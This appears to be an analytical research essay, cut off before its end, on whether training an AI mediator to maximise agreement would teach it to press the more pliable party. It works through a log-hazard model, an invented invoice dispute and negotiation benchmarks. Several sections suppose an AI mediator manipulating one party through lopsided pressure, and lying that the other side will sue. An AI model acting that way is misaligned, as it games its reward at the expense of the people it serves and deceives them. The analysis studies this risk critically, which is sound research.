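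## Would an agreement reward teach a mediator to press the pliable party?

The results that Wei and colleagues report leave open whether ProMediAgent learned to lean on one side. The case that an agreement reward would teach a mediator to press the pliable party, meaning the one that gives way more easily, rests on six premises:

1. The reward is the same for every deal, whatever the terms.
2. In most disputes, one party concedes more than the other for the same risk of walking out.
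3. The mediator can tell which party that is.
4. Pressure can move a party past its walk-away value without making it leave.
5. The simulated parties used in training walk out less readily than people.
6. Nothing else in training outweighs the incentive.

A mediator could learn to press the pliable party even if the fourth and fifth premises were false. If pressure cannot move anyone past their walk-away value, the pliable party gets a poor share of the gain but never ends up worse off than with no deal. If simulated parties leave as readily as people do, the mediator at least learns how likely people are to leave when pressed.

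### Closing the gap at the least risk

Suppose each message of pressure makes the party that receives it concede *k* dollars, and carries a probability *q* that the party walks out. Messages to one party do not affect the other. It helps to replace *q* with the log-hazard

λ = −ln(1 − *q*)

For small risks the two are nearly equal, since a 1% risk gives a λ of 0.01005. The advantage of λ is that it adds up from one message to the next, whereas the probabilities of staying have to be multiplied. If the mediator sends *n*_H messages to the homeowner and *n*_C to the contractor, the chance that both are still there at the end is

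chance of a deal = e^−(λ_H · *n*_H + λ_C · *n*_C)

With a reward of 1 for a deal and 0 for none, this chance is also the average reward, so training favours whatever makes the sum in the exponent smallest. The two parties' concessions, *d*_H and *d*_C, must together close the gap between their positions. Because a party that concedes *d* dollars has received *d*/*k* messages, the sum equals

(λ_H / *k*_H) · *d*_H + (λ_C / *k*_C) · *d*_C

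Each dollar of the gap therefore adds λ/*k* to the risk, and this amount depends only on who concedes that dollar. Shifting a dollar of concession to a party with a lower λ/*k* always improves the chance of a deal, so the best plan is to send every message to the party with the lowest λ/*k*.

In the invented invoice dispute, the gap between $300 and $900 is $600. Suppose the homeowner concedes $50 per message with a 1% risk of leaving, and the contractor concedes $10 per message with a 5% risk. Every $100 the homeowner concedes then adds 0.020 to the exponent, while every $100 the contractor concedes adds 0.513, about 25 times as much.

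| Messages to homeowner (illustration) | Messages to contractor | Settlement | Chance of a deal | Homeowner's gain | Contractor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | $900 | 89% | −$300 | $400 |
| 10 | 10 | $800 | 54% | −$200 | $300 |
| 6 | 30 | $600 | 20% | $0 | $100 |
| 5 | 35 | $550 | 16% | $50 | $50 |

A mediator rewarded for deals does best by sending all twelve messages to the homeowner, who then pays $300 more than court would cost. Sending ten messages to each party lowers the chance of a deal and still ends at $800, because the homeowner moves five times as far per message. A price of $550 would split the saving equally, but the contractor needs 35 messages to get there, and the talks seldom last that long. If the homeowner refuses to pay more than $600, the mediator's best option is the third row, with a 20% chance of a deal.

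The mediator does best to send every message to the party that is easier to move, even if the difference is slight. The formula leaves out both sides' walk-away values and the strength of their cases. If the homeowner's risk of leaving rose above about 23% a message, the homeowner would become the harder one to move, and the mediator would do best to send every message to the contractor instead. That would take 60 messages, with about a 5% chance of reaching agreement. Any agreement would be at $300, which is $200 less than the contractor would collect in court.

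A limit on the length of the talks usually has the same effect, because the pliable party tends to take fewer messages to persuade. If the mediator could send only 20 messages, the routes to $600 and $550 would be too long.

### 1. The reward is the same for every deal

This is true by definition for a pure agreement reward, but developers may not train a mediator on one. Wei and colleagues instead used the verdict of a judge model, which reads the whole dialogue and might give a lower score if a homeowner signed at $900 while complaining bitterly.

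But the judge is asked about progress towards a resolution, not about the terms, and in the dispute over the cat bite it accepted a settlement that the parties had not reached. Its partial credit could even strengthen the incentive to press the pliable party. If the judge counts a concession as an improvement, the mediator is rewarded each time a party gives ground, even before a deal, and the pliable party gives ground more often.

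### 2. One party concedes more cheaply

Simulations suggest that an agreement reward would teach a mediator to press the pliable party. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* used 330 real Chinese disputes and gave one randomly chosen party in each a conflict style. A mediation succeeded if every party accepted the final proposal. The success rate was 82% with no assigned style, 29% when one party was competitive and 88% when one party was accommodating. A second model, GLM-4-Plus, produced the same ordering, with rates of 71%, 42% and 79%.

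The parties also rated their satisfaction out of 100. With one accommodating party, the average was 54.2, slightly below the 54.8 with no style assigned, although more of the talks succeeded. When every party was accommodating, 97% of the mediations succeeded and average satisfaction was 53.4. The researchers call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly while their own needs go unmet. Satisfaction is an unreliable measure here, because the model's ratings matched legal experts' ratings only weakly, and the experts barely agreed with one another. The average also covers all the parties, so it doesn't show whether the accommodating party was less satisfied than the others.

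In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash simulate the basketball jersey dispute that Hale and Gratch also used, giving each party a personality drawn from the range found among people. In all three models, more agreeable parties ended with fewer points (regression coefficients of −4.38, −2.50 and −4.48). Claude also scored higher when its opponent was agreeable. Part of the effect may arise because the researchers made agreeable parties care more about getting an apology, which changes what a deal is worth to them.

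The objection comes from the same study, which found no significant link between any personality trait and the score in 248 conversations between people. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also supports it, comparing 2,000 simulated conversations over five scenarios with conversations in which human participants took part in the same scenarios. The user's extraversion and agreeableness had the largest effect on how the conversation went in the simulations, but the AI's attributes mattered more with people.

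These findings weaken the idea that temperament, as measured by a questionnaire, determines how easily a person gives way, but they do not show that everyone is equally hard to move. A homeowner may concede quickly because money is short, because a lawyer is expensive, or because the contractor lives next door. The argument requires only that λ/*k* differ between the parties to a particular dispute, and two parties would rarely have exactly the same ratio. The finding about people matters more for training, because a mediator that practised on simulated parties with strong temperaments might learn to look for signs of agreeableness that are poor guides to real people.

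### 3. The mediator can tell which party is pliable

The mediator can see much of the evidence for this directly. A homeowner who goes from $300 to $350 after one message has revealed a *k* of $50. The risk that a party will leave is harder to estimate, because a party leaves only once and the mediator has to judge the risk from tone.

Models can judge tone to some degree, but their skill varies a good deal. On Wei and colleagues' test of labelling the parties' statements, Qwen2.5-14B scored 84, the smaller Llama 3.1 scored 73, and GLM-4-9B scored 64.

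ProMediAgent could make little use of this skill, because reinforcement learning does not change how it chooses whom to address. A mediator that writes its own messages and learns from the outcome lacks this protection, because it also learns whom to address.

Such a mediator would not need to understand either party's character. If it learned only to ask whoever conceded last for another concession, the homeowner would receive most of the requests, because the homeowner concedes often and the contractor rarely does. Many of the mediator's messages would sound like encouragement.

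### 4. Pressure can move a party past its walk-away value

People often do not know what they would get by walking away. In the invoice dispute, court would cost the homeowner $600 on average, but a homeowner who expected to pay $950 there would find $900 a fair settlement. Language models overstep even limits that they know. The untrained Qwen3 buyer went over its budget more often when the seller was firmer. No study in this literature has measured how often a mediator's pressure pushes one of the parties past its limit.

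A mediator cannot impose terms, so a party with a clear limit can refuse any deal that exceeds it. A homeowner with a lawyer's estimate, for example, would not pay more than $600. Being able to refuse protects informed parties from a loss, but it does nothing for their share of the gain. If the homeowner holds firm at $600 and there is a deal, the homeowner still pays $600 and the contractor takes the whole $100 saving.

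The chance of a deal is 20% with the limit in place and 89% without it. Few other changes in the mediator's behaviour could raise its reward as much as getting the homeowner to drop the limit, so training would favour any message that makes the homeowner doubt it. The mediator might, for example, dwell on the stress of a court case or on how unpredictable judges are, and such messages need not be false.

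### 5. Simulated parties leave less readily than people

In Wei and colleagues' simulation, talks fail only by running out of turns, so walking out is not a possible outcome. Other researchers find that simulated people stay too long even when they are free to leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with the purchase decisions of real ones. The researchers conclude that the simulators fail to lose interest in the specific cases where the real customer did, rather than being too nice in general. If the same holds for disputes, simulators would misrepresent the party that was about to leave.

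The simulated customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) were also easier to deal with than people. They were uniformly polite, made fewer accusations and changed approach more readily when something did not work. Of GPT-4o's turns, 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% of people's. The researchers say that such simulators create an "easy mode" for the agents under test. In the jersey dispute, Kwon and colleagues found that the models made concessions earlier than people did and kept making them, while human buyers and sellers usually began with the facts.

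The jersey study also contains counter-evidence. GPT-4o mini and Gemini were more likely to leave when the two sides' personalities differed a lot, but people were not. Simulated parties can also be stubborn when instructed to be, as the 29% success rate with one competing party shows. So the bias towards staying is common but not universal, and a developer could reduce it by choosing the simulator carefully.

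If nobody can leave, λ is zero for both parties, and the mediator can only improve by using fewer messages. It then learns to press whichever party moves furthest per message, even one that would walk out in real life. Suppose a hot-tempered homeowner concedes $50 a message but has a 30% chance of leaving each time. With real people, sending every message to the homeowner would succeed about 1% of the time, and sending every message to the contractor about 5%. In a simulation where nobody leaves, both plans always work, but pressing the homeowner takes 12 messages and pressing the contractor takes 60. The mediator would learn to press the homeowner, which is the worse plan with real people, and they might walk away from it as they did from the 2017 Facebook agents.

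### 6. Nothing else in training outweighs the incentive

This premise has the least evidence behind it. The models that write mediators' messages have already learned from human feedback to be polite and balanced, and ProMediAgent's planner learned by imitation before reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning was short and used a sixth of the learning rate for imitation. A mediator's neutrality may well survive training that short, but nobody has measured whether it survives longer training with an agreement reward.

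A mediator rewarded for agreement would do most of its learning in talks with a firm party, where pressing the other side is the easiest way to get a deal. It learns from groups of practice runs that contain both successes and failures. If it practised in groups of eight, as Bergemann and colleagues' negotiators did, and each run had the average success rate from the simulations of conflict styles, about 94% of the groups with one competing party would contain both, compared with about 64% of the groups with one accommodating party.

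A norm of neutrality may also fail to catch the behaviour. Each message to the homeowner can be courteous, accurate and free of any opinion about who is right, because the bias lies in how many messages go to each side. A model trained to avoid taking sides in what it writes has not necessarily learned to balance how often it writes to each party. Even if the mediator had been instructed to ask both parties for concessions equally often, the invoice dispute would still have ended at $800.

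### Replies that change the arithmetic

The derivation assumes that the twelfth message carries the same risk as the first. People usually get more annoyed as requests pile up, which gives the mediator a reason to spread them out. The rule is then to keep pressing one party until the next message to it would add more risk per dollar than a message to the other.

How much rising resistance spreads the pressure between the parties depends on how fast it grows. Suppose the log-hazard rises in proportion to the number of messages, so that the second message to a party is twice as risky as the first and the third three times as risky. The chance of closing the whole gap through the homeowner falls from 89% to 46%, but this is still the best plan. The contractor would be worth approaching only after the homeowner's 25th message, and the gap closes at the twelfth. If the log-hazard instead grows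 by half with each message, the best plan is eleven messages to the homeowner and five to the contractor, which settles at $850 about 9% of the time. Rising resistance matters most when the two parties are similar, because the best plan then changes from pressing only one party to dividing the pressure almost evenly.

Another reply is that the firm party may have more room to move. The contractor's $900 demand is $400 above what court would bring him, while the homeowner's $300 offer is $300 below what court would cost her. A contractor who knows his demand is padded may come down in large steps. If he moved more than about $255 at a time, with the same 5% risk of leaving each time, pressing him would put the agreement at less risk than pressing the homeowner. In some disputes, then, the party who sounds firmer would bear the pressure, which gives mediators a good reason to question extreme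 opening positions. But the pressure would still fall on whoever could be moved with the least risk to the agreement.

The best reply is that in disputes with several issues, a mediator can suggest an exchange, such as a refund in return for removing a bad review, that leaves both sides better off than their last positions. Such a suggestion closes part of the gap with little risk that anyone leaves, so even a pure agreement reward favours it over pressure. Hale and Gratch instructed both their human and their AI mediators to help the parties reach agreements that benefited both, but an instruction does not show what a mediator would do after long training on deals alone. Once the parties have made the useful exchanges, the remaining conflict is like the invoice dispute, where every dollar one side gains comes from the other.

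### Why the parties may not believe the mediator

Pressure works only if the party being pressed takes it seriously. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a mediator who wants only a settlement has trouble being believed. The model in Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) concerns wars, but it fits the invoice dispute quite well. One player is content with things as they are, like a homeowner who has not paid. The other might be willing to fight, like a contractor who might sue. The mediator has some private information about whether the second player would fight and can pass it on. The first player then makes a single offer, and the second accepts it or fights.

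The mediator's payoff has two parts. It values the first player's share of the settlement by a factor β, which measures its bias towards that player, and it pays a cost if there is a conflict:

payoff = β · *x* if they settle at *x*, and β · *p* − *c* if they fight

Here *p* is the first player's chance of winning a fight and *c* is the mediator's loss from failure. An unbiased mediator has β = 0, so it gets zero for any deal and −*c* for no deal, which is an agreement reward with a penalty for failure.

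Suppose the mediator learns that the second player is probably unwilling to fight. If it says so, the first player offers less, which raises the risk of a fight. If it lies and says that the second player is willing to fight, the first player offers more and the risk falls. With the values Kydd uses for his figures, his formulas give a 20% chance of conflict after the honest report and about 3% after the lie. An unbiased mediator would therefore always say that the second player is willing to fight, whatever it had learned. A first player who understands this learns nothing from the warning and ignores it.

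The mediator is believable only if it cares enough about the first player's terms. With the same values, β has to lie between about 0.8 and 1.4, so the mediator must want a good deal for the first player roughly as much as that player does. Kydd gives two examples. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but he sympathised with Britain and they did not believe him. In 1999 an envoy from Russia, which sympathised with Serbia, warned Serbia's leader that NATO might invade, and Serbia accepted terms.

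Suppose an AI mediator told every homeowner that the contractor was ready to sue. If Kydd is right, homeowners would soon stop conceding $50 a message, and the reward would have trained a tactic that no longer worked. But this depends on the parties knowing that the mediator was trained to get settlements, and a homeowner using a mediation service may not know that. A simulated homeowner may respond to every warning as if it were true, and then the mediator would meet disbelief only after training. The contractor may also see through the warnings when the homeowner does not. The contractor would then become firmer while the homeowner stayed pliable, and the reward would favor pressing the homeowner even more.

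Kydd's model covers only one part of a mediator's work, passing on information about how determined the other side is. It leaves out proposing terms, calming people down and finding trades, and a party can judge a proposal on its merits without trusting whoever makes it.

Kydd also sets aside an older theory in which the mediator is an automaton that follows a fixed rule. To get honest information from the parties, such a mediator must sometimes let the talks fail even when it knows enough to save them. Kydd doubts that a human mediator who wants to prevent conflict would keep to that rule. The rule is more practical now than in 2003, because a developer could write it into an AI mediator. An agreement reward would train the mediator to abandon the rule, because every deliberate failure scores worse than a deal.

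### The experiment that is missing

A short search found no experiment that varies the parties' temperaments while training a mediator on an agreement reward, so the claim is untested. Of the two closest studies, *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* varied the parties' conflict styles, but its mediators were not trained on outcomes and the researchers did not report which party conceded. Wei and colleagues trained a mediator but did not vary the parties' temperaments.

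A direct test could use simple programs as the parties, like the opponents that conceded on a schedule in Chang's experiments. The experimenter could then set exactly how much each party concedes per message and how likely it is to leave, instead of relying on a language model to be agreeable when told to. The same mediator would handle the same disputes before and after training, and the experimenter would count the messages pressing each side and record the price. Swapping the parties' temperaments would separate the effect of temperament from the effect of being the homeowner or the contractor.

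The derivation predicts that, as training goes on in such a test, the share of pressure aimed at the party with the lower λ/*k* would rise towards 100%, and settlements would drift towards the other party's opening position. The target should also change abruptly when the ratios cross. In the invoice dispute, a mediator should switch from pressing the homeowner to pressing the contractor once the homeowner's risk of leaving passes about 23% a message. If the mediator divided its messages between the parties both above and below that threshold, or kept pressing whichever party it had pressed before, then habits from earlier training or rising resistance would be influencing its behaviour more than the reward.

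## Agreement rate as a measure of performance

Researchers also use the agreement rate to compare finished systems, including systems they trained for other goals. Testing a mediator does not change its behavior, but a developer who tests several and keeps the one with the highest rate selects for whatever wins agreements. Many of the worries about training on agreement therefore apply here too. In the invoice dispute, a mediator with an 89% chance of a deal at $900 would score higher than one with a 20% chance at $600, although $900 lies outside the zone of agreement. The rate also means little without an estimate of how many of the disputes ought to settle.

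### How many disputes should end in a deal

In disputes like the invoice, settling always saves $100 in court costs, so the right agreement rate is 100%. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, about 35% of scenarios have no zone of agreement, so the right rate is about 65%. Let *W* be the share of disputes that have a zone and *A* the agreement rate. Then

share of disputes that end in a loss for someone ≥ *A* − *W*

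because only disputes with a zone can end in a harmless deal. If negotiators agreed in every scenario of that simulator, at least 35% of the talks would leave one side worse off than walking away.

This is only a minimum. A rate of 65% could come from negotiators who made every worthwhile deal and no others, or from negotiators who agreed in all the scenarios without a zone of possible agreement and in 46% of those with one.

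An agreement rate below *W* does not by itself show that the negotiators missed good deals, because a party with almost nothing to gain may have sound reasons to leave. According to *PieArena*, a party that is indifferent between an agreement and walking away may rationally walk away because of risk, effort or reputation. For example, a homeowner who can either settle for $600 or pay $600 in court may reasonably refuse to settle.

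Outside a simulator, *W* is usually unknown. For example, the judge model classified 91% of ProMediAgent's disputes as resolved, but nobody has estimated how many of those parties should have settled.

### Private limits and missed deals

Parties who don't know each other's limits will miss some deals even when a zone of possible agreement exists. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this is unavoidable under fairly general conditions. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, and neither can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. If both take part voluntarily and act in their own interest, and no outsider puts in money, no procedure can complete every worthwhile trade and no others.

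Each side can gain by misstating its limit. A mediator could remove this incentive by charging the buyer the seller's lowest price and paying the seller the buyer's highest price, since neither side's own statement would then affect what it pays or receives. But if the buyer would pay up to 0.9 and the seller would take 0.4, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.9, so someone else has to pay the remaining 0.5.

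The standard example makes the buyer's value *v* and the seller's value *c* equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade is worthwhile when *v* is greater than *c*, which happens in half of cases. The best voluntary scheme completes a trade only when

*v* ≥ *c* + 1/4

If the possible pairs of values form a square with sides of 1, the pairs that meet this condition form a triangle with two sides of 3/4. Its area is ½ × (3/4)² = 9/32, so about 28% of cases end in a trade.

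The best scheme therefore closes only 56% of the worthwhile trades, but it captures 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain because the trades it misses are those with the least at stake. An evaluator who looked only at the number of deals would greatly overestimate the loss.

The midpoint rule from Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery talks is one procedure that reaches this limit. With a single round, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own rule. A buyer with a value of 0.6 then offers about 0.48 and a seller with a value of 0.5 asks for about 0.58, so they don't trade, although a trade would have been worth 0.1.

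If an evaluator tested agents on this mix of buyers and sellers, an agreement rate above 50% would prove that someone had accepted a loss. A rate between 28% and 50% would mean that the parties had been more candid than was in their interest, or that some had accepted losses. A rate below 28% might reflect poor bargaining or just caution. Other mixes would give different percentages. The theorem does not apply when both sides know that a deal is worthwhile. In the invoice dispute, if both sides know what the court is likely to award and that going to court would cost them $100 between them, a mediator could propose $550.

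### An experiment with human and AI mediators

Hale and Gratch compared mediators in the jersey dispute, with 164 people playing the seller. Neither side could propose a final deal or walk out until they had exchanged eight messages.

| Mediator | Disputes | Settled | Walked out | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 29 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 27 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 21 | 29 | 58.0% |

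The AI mediator had the fewest impasses, but differences at least this large would occur about 53% of the time if the kind of mediation had no effect (p = .53). Hale and Gratch therefore do not claim that the AI mediator changed the impasse rate.

The human mediators, recruited online, had the highest impasse rate, although they earned a bonus only if the parties reached a deal. This is weak evidence that such bonuses don't increase agreement, because the groups were small and no human mediators worked without the incentive.

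OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute. Hale and Gratch chose a model because human buyers often do not get angry, and they wanted disputes that needed mediation. More than half of the disputes without a mediator ended in impasse, compared with about one in five in an earlier collection of the same dispute between people. This difference is much larger than any between the mediators. Part of it may be due to the model buyer, so these rates may not carry over to disputes between two people.

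It is also unclear how many of the walk-outs were mistakes. Anyone who walked out lost their bonus, so any deal was at least as good financially. In the story, though, a seller who walks out keeps the buyer's money and leaves their own review of the buyer up, which is worth about 55 points out of 100 by the average seller's stated preferences. A deal in which the seller gives a full refund, the buyer's review is removed and the seller's review stays up is worth only about 46. If the buyer also apologises, the deal is worth about 61 to the seller and 57 to the buyer, who would have 14 after a walk-out. So there are deals that both sides would prefer to a walk-out, but some natural-looking compromises are worse for the average seller than walking out.

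In the one failed dispute that Hale and Gratch reproduce, a human mediator suggested a refund in return for the jersey. Both sides accepted this but then could not agree on who should apologise. The dispute adds as much to the impasse rate as one in which neither side conceded anything.

Other measures separated the mediators better. A mediator could step in after each message from the buyer or seller. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of these points, and the human mediators did so at 7%. A language model labeled the messages, and its labeling of the human mediators' messages was generous. It counted one as a trade-off that only told both sides they would have to compromise. The AI mediator offered specific packages, such as a return for a full refund with both reviews updated. A model also rated the negative emotion in sellers' messages on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating fell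 from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator wrote, but did not fall significantly after the human mediators wrote.

Hale and Gratch also measured how much room for trade each dispute offered:

room for trade = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sides' points

The measure of room for trade is 0 if both sides spread their 100 points over the issues in the same proportions, and it approaches 1 if they care about different issues. Where there was more room for trade, joint points were higher with the AI mediator than with the human mediators, though the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .056). The same pattern appeared in the seller's points (p = .04) but was not clear in the buyer's (p = .16).

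Average joint points depend partly on the agreement rate, because a walk-out scores zero. A mediator can raise the average by improving deals or by preventing walk-outs. Comparing joint points only among settled disputes would show whether the deals were better, although the mediators might have settled different kinds of dispute.

### How large the experiment would have to be

The number of disputes needed in each group to detect a difference between two impasse rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is approximately

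*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the observed rates of 47.3% and 58.0%, *n* is about 340 disputes per group, roughly six times as many as Hale and Gratch had. A comparison between the AI mediator and no mediator would need about 800 per group, because that gap is smaller.

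If the true gap between AI and human mediators were the observed 10.7 percentage points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 points in the AI mediator's favour to about 8 points in the human mediators' favour, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or some harm from using the AI mediator. Detecting a true gap of half the observed size would take about 1,350 disputes per group.

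These numbers measure only whether the parties settled. To show that a mediator favours one side, an experimenter also needs data on the terms, which only settled disputes provide. With about half the disputes ending in agreement, the experimenter would have to run roughly two disputes for every price needed.

### Deal rates beside gains

Researchers can easily run thousands of simulated negotiations, so chance affects the results less than the choice of measure does. They also set both sides' limits, so they know which talks should end in a deal. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 1,800 price negotiations against a program whose private limit the researchers knew. It reports separate agreement rates for talks with a zone of agreement and talks without one, where any agreement is a failure. For talks with a zone, it also reports the share of the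 gain the model took per deal. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the gain they took. An overall agreement rate would have made them look almost identical. For a mediator, an evaluator would have to report each party's share separately.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares models with a theoretical benchmark. A seller that makes goods for $30 a unit bargains with a buyer that resells them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Both sides can profit from trade, and in the equilibrium the paper computes, they always reach a deal, after 1.25 rounds on average.

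In the main runs, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself. They agreed in 98.9% of talks and realised 95.4% of the possible gain, but the deals took almost three rounds on average. Liang and Xu account for delay by multiplying each side's profit by a discount factor once for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.7, for example, a deal in round three counts for 49% of its value. After this correction, the models kept 66.2% of the possible gain, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark.

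Discounting for delay changes the ranking. Before discounting, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash both realised 98.7% of the gain. Afterwards, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 79.3% and Qwen3-Max last with 50.8%, although Qwen3-Max had reached a deal every time. The importance of this reversal depends on how harmful delay is. A round between two models takes seconds, and Liang and Xu describe their discounting as a stress test.

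The instructions told every model to reject any contract that would lose it money, but the weakest model from each company still accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of cases on average, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 36.2%. In most of these cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. The strongest models never accepted a loss-making contract. The agreement rates barely reflect this difference, at 96.8% for the weakest models and 100% for the strongest. Since all these talks had a zone of agreement, *A* − *W* is below zero for the weakest models and cannot reveal their losses.

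The agreement rate also did not show how the models divided the gain. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max both reached agreement in every talk, but the buyer got 38% of the gain when GPT-5.2 played both sides and 91% when Qwen3-Max did.

Some benchmarks combine agreement and terms in a single score. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, built AgoraBench, in which models bargain over nine kinds of goods, such as cameras and wine. They score the buyer as follows:

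MERIT = 1.01 × *CS* + 0.88 × *NP* + 1.10 × *AR* for a deal, and 0 for no deal

*CS* is the buyer's share of the gain, and *NP* is how far the price came down from the seller's first price towards the seller's cost. *AR* measures how closely the item resembles the one the buyer wanted. When only one item is on sale, *AR* is 1 for every purchase, so any deal earns 1.10 points before the price is counted.

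In one camera negotiation scored with MERIT, the seller asked $550, the buyer's budget was $500 and the seller's cost was $400. A buyer that always paid $500 would score 1.40 and make no profit. A buyer that got the camera for $450 in half its talks and failed in the rest would make an average of $25 a talk but score only 1.10 on average.

The published results contain a similar reversal. Oh and colleagues tested three ways of running a buyer. In ReAct, the model reasons before each move. In OG-Narrator, a program raises the offer in equal steps from 50% to 100% of the budget, and the model supplies the words. In their own method, the model is given the MERIT formula and told to maximise the score. The results here are for single items, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller. Profit is the budget minus the price, and failed talks count as zero.

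| Buyer | Method | Agreement rate | MERIT | Average profit per talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ReAct | 99.8% | 1.457 | $6.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OG-Narrator | 67.1% | 1.856 | $40.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MERIT in the prompt | 99.8% | 1.778 | $19.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | ReAct | 99.6% | 1.849 | $22.50 |
| GPT-5.1 | OG-Narrator | 50.4% | 1.423 | $25.10 |
| GPT-5.1 | MERIT in the prompt | 99.1% | 2.027 | $30.70 |

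With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the buyer, OG-Narrator has by far the lowest agreement rate and the highest profit. It also beats the researchers' own method on MERIT, although they describe the additional measures as consistent with their main findings. With GPT-5.1, OG-Narrator earns slightly more than ReAct but ranks well below it on MERIT, because half its negotiations failed and each failure loses the 1.10 points.

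A low agreement rate can still be a sign of bad bargaining. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the buyer, OG-Narrator reached a deal in only 12.2% of its talks and averaged $6.30 in profit per talk, compared with $14.40 for ReAct. These averages combine cheap and expensive goods, so a few talks over cameras may affect them more than many over cups.

An earlier version of the benchmark, by the same research group, shows a milder reversal among older models. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score under another name. GPT-3.5 Turbo closed the largest share of deals, 88.5%, but scored 1.257, while Gemini 1.5 Pro closed 80.3% and had the highest score, 1.381. The 2026 paper reprints these results, so they do not independently confirm its finding.

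Oh and colleagues derived the weights in MERIT from people's choices between pairs of negotiations. The score predicted those choices better than profit did (0.80 against 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But in the survey as they describe it, people compared one purchase with another, never a purchase with a failed negotiation. The 1.10 points therefore reflect how much people care about getting the right item. In single-item talks, though, those points measure only the value of a deal over no deal, which the survey did not cover.

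## Rewards based on the terms of the deal

A developer can reward a mediator only for how much better off the deal leaves each party, without the fixed bonus that the MERIT score gives for any deal in single-item talks.

### Four formulas for one invoice

Let *g*_C be the contractor's gain and *g*_H the homeowner's. In the invented invoice dispute, a settlement at *p* dollars makes them *p* − 500 and 600 − *p*. A developer could combine them in at least four ways:

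joint gain = *g*_C + *g*_H

smallest gain = the lower of *g*_C and *g*_H

Nash product = *g*_C × *g*_H

zone rule = 1 if neither gain is negative, otherwise 0

All four give 0 if the talks fail. The Nash product is named after the mathematician John Nash, who proved in 1950 that choosing the deal with the highest product is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, including that equally placed parties gain equally and that no other deal would be better for both.

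| Outcome (illustration) | Contractor's gain | Homeowner's gain | Joint gain | Smallest gain | Nash product | Zone rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle at $900 | $400 | −$300 | 100 | −300 | −120,000 | 0 |
| Settle at $800 | $300 | −$200 | 100 | −200 | −60,000 | 0 |
| Settle at $600 | $100 | $0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Settle at $550 | $50 | $50 | 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Settle at $500 | $0 | $100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
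| Go to court | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Joint gain is 100 at every price, so it scores $900 and $550 the same. The other three rewards score $550 higher than $800 and $900. The zone rule does so only because $550 lies inside the zone of agreement, and it gives $500 and $600 the same score as $550.

Each formula scores some outcomes badly. The smallest gain and the Nash product score settlements at $500 and $600 no higher than court, although either price would save one of the parties $100. The zone rule scores a $900 settlement no lower than court, so it gives the mediator no reason to prefer a breakdown to a bad deal. Scoring deals outside the zone −1 would fix that. The Nash product can also reward a bad deal when no zone exists. If walking away cost the homeowner only $450, a settlement at $475 would leave each side $25 worse off, but the product of the two losses would be +625, so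 a program has to check the signs before multiplying.

When a negotiation covers several issues, joint gain depends on the terms, but rewarding it can still favor a deal that leaves one side worse off than walking out. In Hale and Gratch's jersey dispute, one natural compromise was worth about 9 points less to the average seller than walking out. If the buyer gained 43 points from the same deal compared with walking out, the joint gain would still be about 34.

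*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among AI negotiators. In more than 5,000 games played by over 30 models, more capable agents reached more efficient outcomes together, but stronger agents also took more from weaker ones. An evaluator who tracked only joint gain would miss how much the stronger agents took.

Researchers who use joint gain as a goal can overlook the same thing. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose mediators for an earlier stage, when people choose which AI agents will bargain for them. In one of their constructed examples, each side picks a cheap or an expensive model, and one side can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Left alone, both sides pick the cheap model, the one side uses the tool, and each earns 3.90. If a platform bans the tool, the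 side that lost it earns 3.85 and the other earns 4.62. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe this as an improvement because the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, although one side is worse off. They note that a mediator could pursue fairness or the Nash product instead of the total.

### What a mediator would learn from each formula

The earlier model of pressure, in which the homeowner is much easier to move than the contractor, shows how much the choice of formula matters. Multiplying each score by the chance of reaching that deal gives the average reward for each plan:

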